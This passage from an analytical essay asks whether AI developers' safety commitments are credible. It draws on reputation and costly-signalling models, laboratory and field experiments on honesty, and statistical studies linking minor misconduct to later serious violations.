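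Inattention is a larger problem, because outsiders seldom know that a breach was deliberate. Suppose that a reliable developer, one that would honour a costly promise, never breaks a cheap one on purpose. An unreliable developer does so 10% of the time when it remembers the promise. Both are equally likely to forget. An observer who starts at 50% should then revise as follows:

| Chance of forgetting a cheap promise | Probability of reliability after a breach | Probability of reliability after a kept promise |
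|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 53% |
| 1% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 42% | 53% |
| 50% | 48% | 53% |

If both kinds of developer have a 20% chance of forgetting a small promise, a reliable one breaks it 20% of the time and an unreliable one 20% + (80% × 10%) = 28% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a breach is 0.20 / 0.28, or about 0.71, which lowers the estimated probability that the developer is reliable only from 50% to 42%. Forgetting therefore removes most of a breach's value as evidence. The last column does not change, because forgetting makes both kinds of developer less likely to keep the promise by the same proportion. If unreliable developers are also more forgetful, perhaps because they assign fewer people to compliance, a breach regains some of that value.

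Inattention also affects how harshly people should react to a breach. The blog yyasuda (2005) quotes the economist Jean Tirole on this point. If everyone can see exactly what a firm did, threatening an extreme punishment does no harm, because no firm ever provokes it. If mistakes are unavoidable, people will sometimes have to punish an innocent firm, and the harshest punishment may no longer be best. But the milder the reaction to small breaches, the less an unreliable company loses by committing one on purpose and calling it an oversight.

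xAI's release of a coding model that failed the company's own six-day-old condition is the nearest thing in the record to a deliberate breach. Because xAI published the failing score itself, it must, on the rule's terms, have expected to lose less from a noticed breach than it would have lost by holding the model back. Since holding a model back is not especially cheap, this puts a looser limit on how much xAI valued its reputation than a missed deadline of the same visibility would.

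### Evidence from online sellers

Sellers on eBay resemble the firms in these models fairly closely, because they trade repeatedly with strangers who cannot inspect the goods, and buyers leave public ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a set of eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings came 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less.

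Both results fit the theory. The fall in sales is the kind of loss that the rule requires. Later complaints may have come faster because a seller whose reputation has already suffered has less reason to protect what is left. They could also have come faster because some sellers were worse than others, or because the trouble that caused the first complaint also caused the next.

Sellers also received more negative ratings just before they left eBay than their career average. A seller who is about to leave has no future sales to lose, so these sellers may have been cashing in on their reputations, as the theory predicts. But Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. A seller who fell ill, shipped late, collected complaints and gave up would produce the same pattern without being dishonest.

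Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) provide a cleaner test of the chance of notice, using a change on eBay that led buyers to report more accurately on sellers. They concluded that the market improved mainly because the change reduced moral hazard, the temptation to behave worse when others cannot observe you, so existing sellers behaved better. Sellers did not leave at a higher rate after the change, as they should have if the improvement had come from driving out bad sellers.

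This suggests that disclosure rules or outside audits could influence developers, but only to a limited extent. Better reporting raises p, the probability that a broken promise is detected, but p cannot exceed 1. If the loss L is smaller than the cost of a pause, a self-interested company will break its promise even if detection is certain. The eBay evidence also doesn't show whether a seller who is honest about a $10 item would be honest about a $10,000 one, which is closer to the question about developers.

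### Where AI developers differ from the models

A reputation is worth building if a company can use it many times. A developer publishes several model reports a year, so it has many chances to show that it keeps small promises, but it may face only a handful of costly thresholds. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a weak store is certain to imitate a strong one only while at least five rounds remain. If people give a developer a 10% chance of being the strong type, and it expects three more costly thresholds, it may give way at the next one.

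The models also assume that everyone can tell whether a firm kept its promise. Google and its critics disagreed about whether an improved reasoning mode counted as a new model, and Zhu found that many changes to safety frameworks went unannounced. When compliance is this hard to judge, a company can read its promise narrowly, an option the chain store lacked. Klein and Leffler noted in passing that a seller gains more from cheating if its customers forget, or if new and ignorant customers keep arriving. Both seem likely in the AI industry, where much of the public started paying attention only recently.

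These games treat the firm as a single player whose preferences never change. Real companies change leaders, and a chief executive who expects to leave soon will not bear most of the loss that follows a breach. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this sort of impatience can make a weak store give way at the first challenge. If the absence of a competitor is worth 2 to the store, this happens when it values each round at less than a third of the one before. Lapses under one management may also be weak evidence about the next. Rotemberg and Saloner similarly point out that the threat of an endless price war loses its force if the firms in the industry change over time.

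The most serious mismatch is that a developer might come to believe its next model will end the game, by giving it a lasting lead over its rivals or enough money and influence that public trust no longer matters to it. Its next decision is then equivalent to the last town, because the loss L shrinks towards zero just as the gain from going ahead becomes enormous. Its record on small promises would not have revealed this in advance. The company would still keep its word only if it had some reason other than reputation, such as fear of the harm.

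Few companies could be sure that they had reached the point where their reputation no longer matters, and this uncertainty gives a self-interested company some reason for caution. If the firm with $2 billion of goodwill thinks there is a 50% chance that its reputation will still matter after the next launch, its expected loss from a public breach is $1 billion. That is enough to make it keep a promise that costs $900 million, but not the one that costs $5 billion.

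## Costly signalling and what makes a safety promise believable

A company that means to keep an expensive promise can try to prove its sincerity before it has a track record, by doing something that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal.

### Why expense alone proves nothing

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition for such a signal in a 1973 paper about hiring. Employers in his model cannot see which applicants are able, but they can see how much education each one has. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, and each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the able worker studies, spending 0.75 to gain 1. The less able worker does not, because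 it would cost 1.5 to gain 1. Employers can then identify the able workers by their education, although in the model it teaches them nothing useful. If employers ask for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker study and employers cannot tell them apart.

A signal is informative only if sending it costs insincere senders more than sincere ones and the reward for sending it falls between the two costs. Publishing a safety report fails this test because it costs sincere and insincere companies about the same.

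It is less obvious why a pause should be a believable signal of concern for safety, since any company that delays a launch loses sales. A pause can distinguish companies that care about safety from those that don't only if they value its benefits differently. Suppose a delay loses $5 billion in sales, and a company that cares about safety values the avoided danger at $2 billion. Its net cost is $3 billion, against $5 billion for an indifferent company. If the trust that a delay earns is worth $4 billion, only the first company delays. If the trust is worth $6 billion, both do, so the delay doesn't show which company cares. If it is worth $2 billion, neither does, so a launch does not prove indifference. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also raises the possibility that even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices on their own.

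*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-ups, starts from the observation that generative AI has made it much easier to produce the signals organisations use to judge candidates. The same presumably holds for safety documents. A detailed safety framework once showed that a company employed people who understood the risks, but a language model can now draft one.

### Tying hands, sinking costs and two later additions

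Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a national leader can make a threat or promise believable. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that the public at home will punish them for breaking, but that costs nothing extra to keep. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the expense whatever happens next. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

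Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as separate mechanisms. For AI developers, the difference matters when the leadership changes. A pause that a company has already taken shows what its managers wanted at the time, whereas a penalty for breaking a promise also constrains their successors.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of costly signal by separating when the sender bears the cost from whether that cost depends on keeping the promise. Real signals usually combine these kinds.

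| Kind of cost | When the company pays | If it keeps its promise | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would bring criticism if broken |
| Sunk | Now | It has still paid | Testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, perhaps repeatedly | It still pays | Monitoring that uses computing power every day |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Safeguards built before any model needs them |

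In the rule C ≤ p × L from the reputation models, tying hands raises the loss L, and reducible costs lower the cost of compliance C. Quek compares a reducible cost to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. A developer that has already built strong safeguards can more easily keep a promise not to release without them, but the safeguards are little evidence of whether it would stop if they turned out to be inadequate.

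Quek also tested which signals people believe. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory. Each saw one kind of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. The experiment measured what people believed, not whether they would have been right. There is some historical reason to doubt tied-hands signals in particular. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of a domestic audience was crucial in any of them.

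### *Decoding Intentions* and the delayed chatbot

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. In their summary, they define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands but is narrower than their own list, because a sender pays sunk and instalment costs whether or not it backs down.

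One of Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's three case studies compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's risks and limitations, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue that it could not recoup. They judged that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

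The delay is weaker evidence than that under Spence's condition. Anthropic was a young company with a small business to lose, and a company that was merely unready to sell a chatbot would have lost just as little by waiting. The delay was also voluntary and did not fulfil a written commitment, since Anthropic had no safety framework until September 2023.

When the report appeared, no developer had yet had to honour a framework at great expense. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that it was still unclear how well such signalling worked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's case that Anthropic's restraint did not last. The critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it later released models it described as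 being at the frontier. Quek had identified this weakness in instalment costs, which a sender can stop paying.

Within weeks, events at OpenAI tested another supposed guarantee, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Murdick pointed out that Altman had often cited this power as a reason for governments to feel reassured. Toner sat on the board, and Axios noted media reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Altman. The board dismissed him that November, but he returned after employees objected in large numbers. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, the episode showed that a board's formal power can fail when the company's staff and investors resist.

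A more recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a company's decision to withhold a model. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because it considered the model's cyberattack abilities too dangerous for broad release. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* summarises press coverage in which sceptics called this hype to attract investment. If withholding a model does attract investors, an insincere company would do it too.

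Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, have since applied the four mechanisms to how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are less optimistic about public promises. A government with bad intentions could promise restraint, wait until AI gave it an overwhelming advantage and then break its word. To deter this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed everything the government stood to gain. They call this the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, can change after the promise. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the country benefited. AI developers face a version of each difficulty, and their customers may have equally little reason to punish a company that breaks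 a safety promise to sell them a better model.

### What backing down costs, by form of promise

Developers make safety promises in several forms, which differ in who can punish a breach and how easily the developer can avoid punishment. The table lists them roughly from least to most binding.

| Form | Who can make backing down expensive | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or interview | Critics who remember it | Call it an intention |
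| Published framework | Critics and staff who compare the text with events | Revise the text first |
| Framework required by law | A regulator, as well as critics | Keep demanding promises in a separate voluntary document |
| Share prospectus | Investors who sue over misleading statements | Warn of a danger without promising to prevent it |
| Embedded outside evaluators | People inside the company who see a breach happen | Limit what they may see or publish |

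Legal duties look much stronger than voluntary commitments, but the size of the penalty matters. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's sales were $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A 3% fine on the 2025 figure would be $138 million, or about one day's sales at the later rate.

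Penalties of this size can make a company publish its reports on time, but they could hardly persuade it to give up a launch worth billions. Once the law requires a report, even an indifferent company has a reason to publish it, so punctuality becomes weaker evidence of good character. A missed report becomes stronger evidence of bad character, because a conscientious company will take more care to meet a legal deadline.

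Some promises may also not be covered by the law. Anthropic's page tracking its voluntary commitments lists both a Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents can put its legal obligations in one and its more ambitious promises in the other, where breaking them may carry no fine.

A prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, exposes the company to lawsuits from investors. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Warning investors of a failure puts a company in a better position if they sue over it. *The State of AI* adds that securities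 law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. A prospectus lets investors sue over lost money but doesn't let anyone make a company pause.

A prospectus may be more informative about the limits of a company's restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. Lying to investors about this would be risky, so the filing is more believable than a company blog post. But investors like to hear that a company will not sacrifice profits, and thezvi thinks Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to pay for safety.

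Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Like better reporting on eBay, their presence makes a broken promise more likely to be noticed but doesn't increase what the company loses when it is. They make the most difference where the public would react strongly if it knew, as it might to a dangerous launch, and the least where people would care little.

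### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company can avoid most of these penalties by changing its promise before it comes due. At a costly threshold, it can keep the promise at a cost of C, break it at an expected loss of p × L, or revise it at a cost of R. A self-interested company keeps the promise only if C is no larger than p × L or R. Suppose a pause would cost $5 billion and an open breach would carry an expected loss of $6 billion. Without the option to revise, the company pauses. If it can revise the promise for $500 million, it does that instead, and it would pause only if pausing cost no more than $500 million.

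People who consider voluntary frameworks empty are in effect claiming that R is close to zero. If so, sincere and insincere companies will sign the same promises and nobody can tell them apart. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* notes that everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the costs of following through. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* applies a similar argument to Anthropic's decision to drop its pause clause in February 2026. The post describes that clause as the only part of the original policy that bound the company, and notes that Anthropic afterwards raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public. Such policies are easy to revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the company had reached version 3.4, though some of the changes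 may have been minor.

The reply is that public criticism makes revision costly. Anthropic's rewrite drew plenty of criticism. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum urges employees and potential recruits to treat Anthropic as a normal company racing its rivals. If they agree, Anthropic could struggle to keep and hire the scarce researchers it depends on. Customers seem to have cared less. Anthropic's quarterly sales rose almost fifteenfold in the year to June 2026, a period that includes the rewrite. Sales might have grown even faster without the criticism, and staff may take longer to leave than customers, but it is hard to believe that R was anywhere near the cost of a long pause.

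Criticism also falls mainly on companies that announce their changes. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause clause, while xAI dropped its numerical release condition without an announcement. If critics punish only the revisions they hear about, they give companies a reason to revise quietly. SB 53 makes this harder for the frameworks it covers by requiring developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

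Timing also affects how hard it is to weaken a promise. Weakening it in the week of a launch looks like an attempt to escape it, whereas the same change would look routine a year before any model is near the threshold. A clause that survives until a model is close to the threshold is therefore better evidence than the same clause on the day the company wrote it, because the easiest opportunities to remove it have passed.

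## Experiments on honesty at small and large stakes

Even if a clause survives until a threshold is near, people still have to honour it. Models of reputation and signalling assume what those people want, but experimenters can observe what people do. In the most widely used design, introduced by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, a subject rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives more money for a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each number should come up by chance, so they can estimate how much the group lied. They can then use this design to test whether people who cheat for a few dollars also break rules elsewhere, and whether cheating increases with the reward.

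### From the die roll to the rest of life

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, recruited 244 passengers as they got off trams and buses in Lyon, and another 35 at the office where fare-dodgers pay their fines. Each rolled a die with three equally likely colours, worth €0, €3 and €5. Afterwards an assistant offered to swap the passenger's used ticket for a free day pass, which revealed who had travelled without a ticket. Among passengers recruited at stops, 63.7% of those without a ticket claimed the €5 colour, compared with 45.8% of ticket holders. If everyone had been honest, about 33% would have claimed it.

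The difference is statistically solid, but any one passenger's claim is only weak evidence of whether that passenger paid. The percentages imply that 130 of the 244 passengers claimed €5 and that exactly half of them had no ticket, compared with about a third of the other 114. The likelihood ratio for a €5 claim is 0.458 / 0.637, or about 0.72. An observer who thought a passenger equally likely to have paid or dodged would therefore lower the chance of having paid only from 50% to 42% after hearing that claim. The evidence is weak partly because a third of honest people roll the €5 colour by chance.

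In *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, Cohn and Maréchal (2015) asked 162 pupils at two Swiss schools to toss ten half-franc coins in private and keep each one that landed heads. Teachers separately rated how often each pupil disrupted class, skipped homework or missed school. Pupils who took all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations worse on the combined rating than pupils who took five, after allowing for age, sex, schooling, family education and cognitive ability. That is a sizeable gap, but adding the number of coins taken to those other factors raised the share of variation in misbehaviour explained only from 30% to 33%.

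The most serious offence in these studies is nurses skipping work while still collecting their pay. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had 165 government nurses in the Indian state of Karnataka roll a die 42 times each, enough to score each nurse individually. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to their clinics over two years. Nurses who scored above the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. A nurse's score did not predict the attendance of the doctor at the same clinic, so badly run clinics are an unlikely explanation.

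Hanna and Wang also tested 669 final-year students, and about a third reported totals that only one honest roller in a hundred would reach. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 points more likely to say they wanted a government job. They had not applied for one, and the result is only weakly significant. Wang cautioned in The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) that the findings do not necessarily apply outside India. According to Dai and colleagues, a Danish study found the opposite relationship between cheating and interest in public jobs.

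Other researchers have found similar links among prisoners, among people whom an experimenter "accidentally" overpaid, and among Indian milk sellers who water their milk. The Lyon, Swiss and Indian papers appear not to have been retracted, but the agreement between separate teams using different subjects is more reassuring. The modern correlations are modest, however, which partly supports Hartshorne and May's 1928 claim that cheating in one setting cannot predict cheating in another.

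None of these studies shows that people who cheat on small things go on to cheat on large ones. Dai and colleagues chose fare-dodging partly because its stakes match those of laboratory games. The die rolls also came too late to serve as forecasts, because the Lyon passengers had already dodged their fares and most of the nurses' absences had already occurred. The evidence supports only a weak tendency for the same people to commit several small offences. Research that matches executives' minor offences to later fraud at their companies comes closer to the question about developers.

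One result from Lyon complicates even the weak tendency. Thirty-three passengers had no ticket but said they never dodged fares. In the die game, where nobody could check, 63.6% of them claimed €5, the same share as among the admitted dodgers. They then played a game about buying tickets for an imaginary bus, in which the researchers could see every choice, and dodged only 23% of the time, compared with 55% for ticketless passengers who admitted to dodging and 15% for ticket holders who said they never did. These people seem to have cared more about appearing honest than about being honest. A company run by such people would behave like the self-interested firm in the reputation models.

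### What happens when the reward grows

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies that used the die roll or something like it, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what honest reporting would earn and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum, the groups averaged 0.23. People therefore passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even though nobody could catch them.

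The size of the reward hardly affected how much subjects lied, though the most they could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Abeler and colleagues found that each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 when they compared different studies and raised it by 0.003 when they compared treatments within the same study. They inferred that still larger rewards were unlikely to make everyone lie to the full. That may be true at $100, but the estimates don't support extending it much further. Extrapolated linearly, the within-study estimate implies that everyone would lie to the full at roughly $250, while the between-study estimate implies that people would become more honest without limit.

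Because this field has had cases of fabricated data, it matters how much the average depends on any one laboratory. In 2021 a journal retracted a famous 2012 paper on honesty pledges after outside researchers showed that the data from its car-insurance experiment were fabricated. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote it and both deny fabricating data, also worked on three of the 90 pooled studies. Those three supplied about 6% of the subjects, too few to change the average much.

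Fear of exposure may explain why larger rewards have little effect on lying. *Incentives and Cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) compared an ordinary die roll with a game in which the subject thinks of a number, rolls a die and says whether the two match. Larger rewards, up to $50, increased lying only in the second game, where even a hidden camera could not expose a liar. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments of four types and concluded that the size of the reward affects dishonesty in games where a subject deceives another player, but not in solitary ones such as the die roll. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, quotes Hertwig's view that dishonesty is "not simply an individual characteristic" but depends on the situation.

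*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd, 2019), the best-known field experiment, found that people were more likely to report a lost wallet when it held more money. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, museums and other front desks in 40 countries, and the researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner. About 40% did so when the wallet held no money, and 51% when it held the equivalent of $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13 and 72% with $94. They attribute the increase to people feeling more like thieves when they keep a fuller wallet. A later replication in China found that many employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe, which suggests that emails undercount honest people.

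If developers' staff react as the clerks did, they might let a report slip without much thought but refuse to release a dangerous model because doing so would feel seriously wrong. The analogy is limited because each wallet had a named owner who would suffer the whole loss, whereas the possible victims of an unsafe model are unknown and the harm may never happen. Launching a model also benefits the developer, whereas keeping a wallet did not benefit the clerk's employer.

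### Gradual slide or abrupt breach

In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian (2015) ran four multi-round experiments to test whether small breaches make larger ones easier. People cheated more in the end when the temptation grew step by step than when it jumped straight to its highest level. They had justified each act to themselves along the way.

Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot (2016) studied brain activity during repeated lying in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*. Subjects advised a partner on how many pennies a jar held, and in some rounds they gained by misleading the partner. The self-serving lies grew with repetition. Brain scans showed that the response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined over time, and the steeper the decline from one lie to the next, the more the following lie grew. An independent replication would be useful because Ariely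 also co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, although that retraction concerned different data.

In four experiments, Köbis, van Prooijen, Righetti and Van Lange (2017) had subjects play business people who could win a contract by corrupting an official. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports that severe corruption was more likely when it was offered from the start than when subjects reached it through a smaller favour, though the payoffs were the same on both routes. Pooled die-roll data also give little support to the idea that small lapses lead to larger ones. Abeler and colleagues found that subjects who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, made lower claims on average than those who reported once.

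These results may be compatible. Welsh and colleagues raised the reward over time, so their subjects faced a stronger temptation at each step. Köbis and colleagues held the reward fixed and made the act worse, so subjects who took the gradual route had to do wrong twice for the same prize. A person can excuse a single severe act as an exception, but a second wrong act is harder to excuse that way. In the pooled studies, subjects repeated a lie for the same few dollars, so neither the reward nor the wrong grew. No journal appears to have retracted any of the three papers on the slide, but none of their findings has been independently repeated nearly as often as the die-roll result.

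A developer's rising commercial rewards resemble the design of Welsh and colleagues, while a single launch worth billions resembles the abrupt offer in Köbis and colleagues. If a developer's conduct worsened gradually, outsiders would get some warning, as they might have from xAI's late framework, late model card and breached release condition, but they would get none before an abrupt breach.

### What a die roll has in common with a launch decision

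The size of the sums is the clearest obstacle to applying these findings to companies. Someone who owns 0.1% of a company gains about $5 million from a decision that raises its value by $5 billion, which is 100,000 times the largest reward in the pooled studies. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that some people refuse to tell a single lie even for €150. Experimenters cannot afford to test how many people would refuse for $5 million.

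Companies also decide in groups, and groups appear to lie more than individuals. Shalvi and colleagues note that when two or more people had to lie together to gain, about a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. People also lie more when the lie benefits someone else, and an executive who breaks a promise can point to the staff and shareholders who gain. Shalvi and colleagues object that most experiments study isolated people whom nobody can catch or punish, which leaves out much of what restrains or encourages lying in a company.

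In one part of a safety framework, a developer tests its own model, sees the result in private and reports whether the model has reached the threshold, much as a subject in these experiments rolls a die and reports the number. In experiments with more than 1,600 subjects, Abeler and colleagues varied the odds of drawing the better-paid result. When those odds rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, apparently because the lie had become more plausible. By the same logic, a developer would be most tempted to falsely report that a model is below the threshold when such a result is plausible, as is often the case when tests are imprecise.

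Repeated testing adds another temptation. Shalvi and colleagues describe an experiment in which subjects rolled a die three times but were supposed to report only the first roll. They lied more than subjects who rolled once, seemingly because reporting a higher number they had actually seen felt less like inventing one. Attempts to repeat this online have had mixed results. A developer that runs several versions of a capability test has a similar excuse if one version gives the convenient answer.

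Abeler and colleagues also had a computer make the draw, so they could look up the true result later. Subjects then exaggerated significantly less, even though nobody could punish them. Outside evaluators who see a developer's raw test results should have a similar effect on what it reports.

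## Statistical studies of minor misconduct and later serious violations

Financial professionals and company executives sometimes stand to gain $5 million by lying, more than any experimenter could offer, and regulators keep records of the ones they catch. Researchers have used these records to test whether people and companies with a history of misconduct are more likely to commit serious violations, and have usually found that they are. This doesn't establish how much a bad record should change anyone's expectations. Most of the studies also follow individuals, while an AI developer's promises bind an organisation.

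### People with a record

The largest study, *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. The median case cost $40,000 in damages, so the study shows that serious misconduct predicts further serious misconduct, but not whether small lapses predict large ones.

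Good Authority's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* offers two explanations for the fivefold figure. Advisers with a record may be more dishonest, or losing a reputation for honesty may leave an adviser little reason to behave well. If the second is right, punishing a first lapse heavily could make the next one more likely, as may have happened with the eBay sellers who received complaints at a faster rate after their first.

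Marital infidelity, a much smaller breach of trust, also predicts professional misconduct. In 2015 hackers published the user data of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people who want an affair. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to lists of Chicago police officers, financial advisers, people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued for financial crimes, and senior executives. For the first three groups, they compared people accused of misconduct, nearly all of them men, with comparable people who had clean records or held similar jobs.

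| Accused group | Number | Paying users among them | Comparison group | Paying users in comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 960 | 2.9% | Officers in the same district | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | Advisers at the same firm and county | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| SEC defendants | 613 | 4.1% | Financial advisers | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| SEC defendants | 569 | 4.0% | Chief executives and finance chiefs | 1.8% | 2.2 |

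A paid account was roughly twice as common among officers accused of misconduct as among the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The absence of an account is almost uninformative, because 97.1% of the accused officers and 98.7% of the others had none. The link also held among advisers with no earlier professional misconduct, so infidelity added some information to their work records. Griffin and colleagues note that past misconduct at work was still the better predictor.

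The data on executives allow an estimate of an actual probability. In a typical year, 5.6% of the public companies in the sample faced a class action from investors or had misstated their accounts. The figure was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about 11%, if the chief executive or finance chief was a paying user. The sample included only 95 such executives, so the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error allows for an increase of about 2 to 9 points. Even at companies with such an executive, no class action or misstatement came to light in almost nine out of ten company-years.

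### Turning a relative risk into a probability

A finding that people with an earlier offence are five times as likely to commit a serious violation means little without the base rate, which is how often the serious violation happens overall. Suppose that 1% of people will commit a serious violation, and that those with an earlier offence on record are five times as likely as the average person to do so. Their risk is 5%, so 95% of them will not commit one.

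| | People | Will commit a serious violation | Will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offence | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Clean record | 9,300 | 65 | 9,235 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

An employer who dismissed all 700 would lose 665 people who were never going to do serious harm and would still employ nearly two-thirds of the future offenders.

The 95% figure does not apply to AI developers, because it results from the rarity of serious violations in the example. An earlier offence is strong evidence, because it appears in the records of 35% of the future offenders and 6.7% (665 of 9,900) of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Few observers would put the chance that a developer breaks an expensive promise as low as 1%. If an observer starts at 20%, evidence this strong raises the chance to 57%, and if the observer starts at 50%, it raises the chance to 84%. Multiplying the starting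 figure by five works tolerably well for rare events, but in the last case it would give an impossible 250%.

The fivefold figure is alarming or reassuring depending on the starting estimate of risk, and the studies of advisers and police officers cannot provide that estimate for developers.

### Companies with a record

Investment managers in the United States must file a form with the SEC that discloses, among other things, past legal and regulatory violations and conflicts of interest. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) tested whether these forms could have warned investors of fraud. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the frauds and more than 40% of the money lost. Those firms were therefore nearly six times as likely as average to commit fraud, and their average fraud cost at least 1.6 times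 as much as the average fraud elsewhere.

This study is the best evidence in the literature that a company's lesser failings can predict its most damaging ones. However, its model also used conflicts of interest and how closely anyone monitored the firm, and 71% of the frauds still happened at firms the model rated as safer. The study also found no sign that investors in risky firms earned better returns or paid lower fees in exchange for the risk. If investors largely ignored public violations, firms lost little by having them on record, and reputation models predict that small breaches will be common under those conditions.

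*Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2015) starts from a form of cheating that benefits the executive directly, the backdating of stock options. A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant, so an executive can make an option worth more by pretending it was granted on an earlier day when the shares were cheaper. According to the researchers' own summary, reposted by the blogger Meyers (2013), they labelled a chief executive "suspect" if at least 30% of the person's option grants and exercises between 1992 and 2009 looked backdated. This produced 249 suspects, and enforcement cases and settlements added 12 more.

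Companies run by these people were more likely to commit fraud to overstate earnings. They were also almost 15% more likely than similar companies to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign that someone has adjusted the figures. The difference is modest. If similar companies did this in 20% of quarters, these companies would have done it in about 23%.

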